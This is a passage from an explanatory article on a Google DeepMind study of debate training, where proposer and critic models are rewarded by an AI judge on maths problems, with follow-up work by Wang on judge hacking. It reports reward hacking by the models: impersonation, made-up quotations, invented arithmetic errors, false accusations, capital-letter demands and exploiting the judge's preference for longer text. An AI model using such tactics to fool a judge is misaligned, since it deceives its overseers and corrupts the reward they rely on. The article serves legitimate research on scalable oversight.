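In the baseline, impersonation became common 30 percent of the way through training. At a quarter of the speed, it would have taken 120 percent of the training run to become common, so the run would have ended first. A baseline with the lower learning rate would show how much this matters, but the researchers don't report one.

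Slow learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The debate-trained proposer learned enough mathematics to beat the baseline's best score, then kept its accuracy for more than half of the run. The researchers think its peak was higher because, with a reliable judge, it kept learning mathematics instead of persuasion. The proposer and critic shared weights, so practice at finding errors could also have made the model better at avoiding them. Training the two as separate models would test this but require twice the memory.

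### A weaker judge and the last word

To weaken the judge, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge deteriorated faster than the ordinary one. It deteriorated most without a critic, less with a critique, and least when the proposer could also reply. The proposer was also least accurate without a critic and most accurate with the reply. With the reply, it was nearly as accurate as it was under the ordinary judge with a single critique. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, adding a reply had made no difference.

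The reply also gave the proposer the last word, which helps show whether the critic in the smaller runs on MATH learned to attack every solution because it spoke last or because of the reward. Google DeepMind's critic bluffed in both versions. Under the weakened judge, it made up quotations, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem and wrote in capitals. When the proposer could answer, the proposer also wrote in capitals and made accusations against the critic. Taking away the critic's last word helped the judge but did not stop the critic from bluffing, which suggests that the reward alone is enough to produce empty criticism.

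### Telling the models to mislead the judge

In another experiment, the researchers told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it followed the instruction, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy was similar to a normally instructed proposer's. This happened with and without a critic, but the judge remained more reliable with one.

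In an early example, the judge struggled with even a crude deception. The problem was to find the smallest whole number n such that n and its second to eighth roots, all rounded down, are different. The proposer found no solution in its own calculation but answered 1024 anyway (the correct answer is 4096). The judge miscalculated the eighth root, then decided that 1024 was the known answer to a competition problem. It ruled against the proposer only after recalculating and finding that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2.

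With the weakened judge, the researchers also tried misleading instructions that told the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack right ones. The proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate, but the judge performed worse. The critic invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this, as one would expect from its reward. The critic loses reward when it defends a wrong solution, so training discourages that, but it earns as much for a successful attack on a right solution as for any other successful attack.

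The researchers call this a mild test because the proposer only had to ignore a sentence in its prompt that conflicted with its reward. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct.

### Persuasion transfers more easily than mathematics

A model trained on true answers does much better on the problems it has practised than on new ones. When the judge's verdict was the reward, the gap in reward between training and validation problems was much smaller. The difference between the two methods was even clearer when the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data.

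This doesn't necessarily count in the judge's favour. The researchers attribute it to the judge making the same mistakes on many problems, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. A trick for fooling the judge therefore carries over to new problems more easily than new mathematics does. If so, a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model a habit that it uses everywhere. The reward would stay high on new problems, so a developer couldn't detect the habit by checking the reward there.

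### What the critic knows and what it can get across

The critic stopped improving early, so the researchers tested whether it had reached the limit of its ability. They trained only the critic on a fixed set of solutions, using the true answers.

In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it earned reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge may be too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

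The critic therefore seems to have more information than it can get the judge to accept, which may partly explain why debate doesn't match training on true answers. The task is also harder than it looks because the judge rules on the final answer, and a flaw in the reasoning doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. The judge may still have to solve the problem itself.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

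In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer texts and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. The researchers add in their blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. So a critic without a word limit can be worse than no critic, and debate training reduces reward hacking only when critiques are short.

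The researchers think current models will hack the judge unless the rules restrict the players. The critic has a natural advantage because it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. All three word limits kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

A 150-word limit also prevents the critic from properly explaining a subtle error. The objection about the minimum fit within the limit because it concerned one unreachable value. An error that appears only after several pages of algebra might not fit, and a proposer could learn to make errors of that kind, though none of the runs tested this.

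The researchers had true answers to help them tune the rules, which a developer working on harder tasks wouldn't have. That developer could still see from the rewards alone that a critic was winning nearly every debate, and treat this as a warning. It would be harder to notice a critic that won a plausible share of debates for bad reasons.

The blog post compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of guilt. The critic is allowed to lie because the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. The transcripts still disappointed the researchers. They included demands in capital letters that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". As with the smaller runs, the transcripts would be poor examples for another model to imitate.

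### Other remedies and fixed critics

Two simpler changes to the baseline made the results worse. In one, the judge saw two solutions to a problem and rewarded the better one. The proposer learned to hack these comparisons faster than it had learned to hack verdicts on single solutions. Arnesen and colleagues' one-turn debates had suggested that showing a judge two independent arguments provides much of the benefit of an opponent. This result counts against that idea, although the two sides in those debates always defended different answers, while two solutions to a mathematics problem may share the same mistake.

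The other change required the proposer to write short numbered steps so the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. The researchers suspect the format distracted the model from the mathematics.

The researchers' preliminary runs with fixed critics, which did no better than having no critic, seem to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N tests, where a fixed critic was enough. The critics' instructions may explain the difference. Arcadia's critic had to attack every solution, while Google DeepMind's default critic was told to confirm solutions that looked right, and it often conceded before training. The researchers don't say which instructions the fixed critics had, but if they had the default ones, they would have kept conceding, and a proposer that could fool them would have gone unchallenged. A fixed critic told to attack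 every solution would be a fairer comparison for the trained one.

Any of three differences could explain why the judge held up here but not in the smaller training runs. Google DeepMind's critic tried similar tactics but had few words to use on them. The judge could also reason at length before deciding, and the problems left the models more to learn. But the collapse without word limits suggests that the limits were essential.

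### Follow-ups

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment as of December 2026. Carro and colleagues say it provided the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, but they still consider it an open challenge to keep models from exploiting the judge.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, questions one of the test's premises, that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. The judge's quality may matter more than the gap in strength between the two models. Google DeepMind's experiment with a weakened judge can't show which explanation is right, because it lowered the judge's quality and changed the gap at the same time.

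Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level word problems without a critic. The judges came from several model families and were nearly all larger than the model in training. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger size advantage was fooled sooner, the opposite of what would be expected if the size gap were decisive. The 0.5-billion model faced a judge 6.3 times its size, and after about 26 training steps that judge accepted half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. The 1.5-billion model took about 90 steps to reach the same point with a judge 4.9 times its size.

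Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less in the end (rank correlation of −0.69). With so few pairings, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. Only one judge was smaller than the model in training, and it solved the problems about equally well, so the results give little evidence about clearly weaker judges. They suggest that a developer should choose the best judge available, rather than rely on the judge being larger than the model it supervises.

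The proposers in Wang's study did not need impersonation or capital letters to get wrong answers accepted. In one accepted solution, a model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A critic could have pointed out the error in one line, but none of Wang's runs included a critic.

Google DeepMind's researchers want to extend debate training to tasks without a definite answer, such as open-ended research or writing, where they expect judges to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive ones. To measure progress without true answers, they propose training with smaller models and treating the verdicts of a more powerful judge, not used in training, as correct. This would reveal tricks that work only on the weaker judge used in training. If both judges shared a weakness, such as a preference for longer text,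 a proposer that exploited it would appear to be improving.
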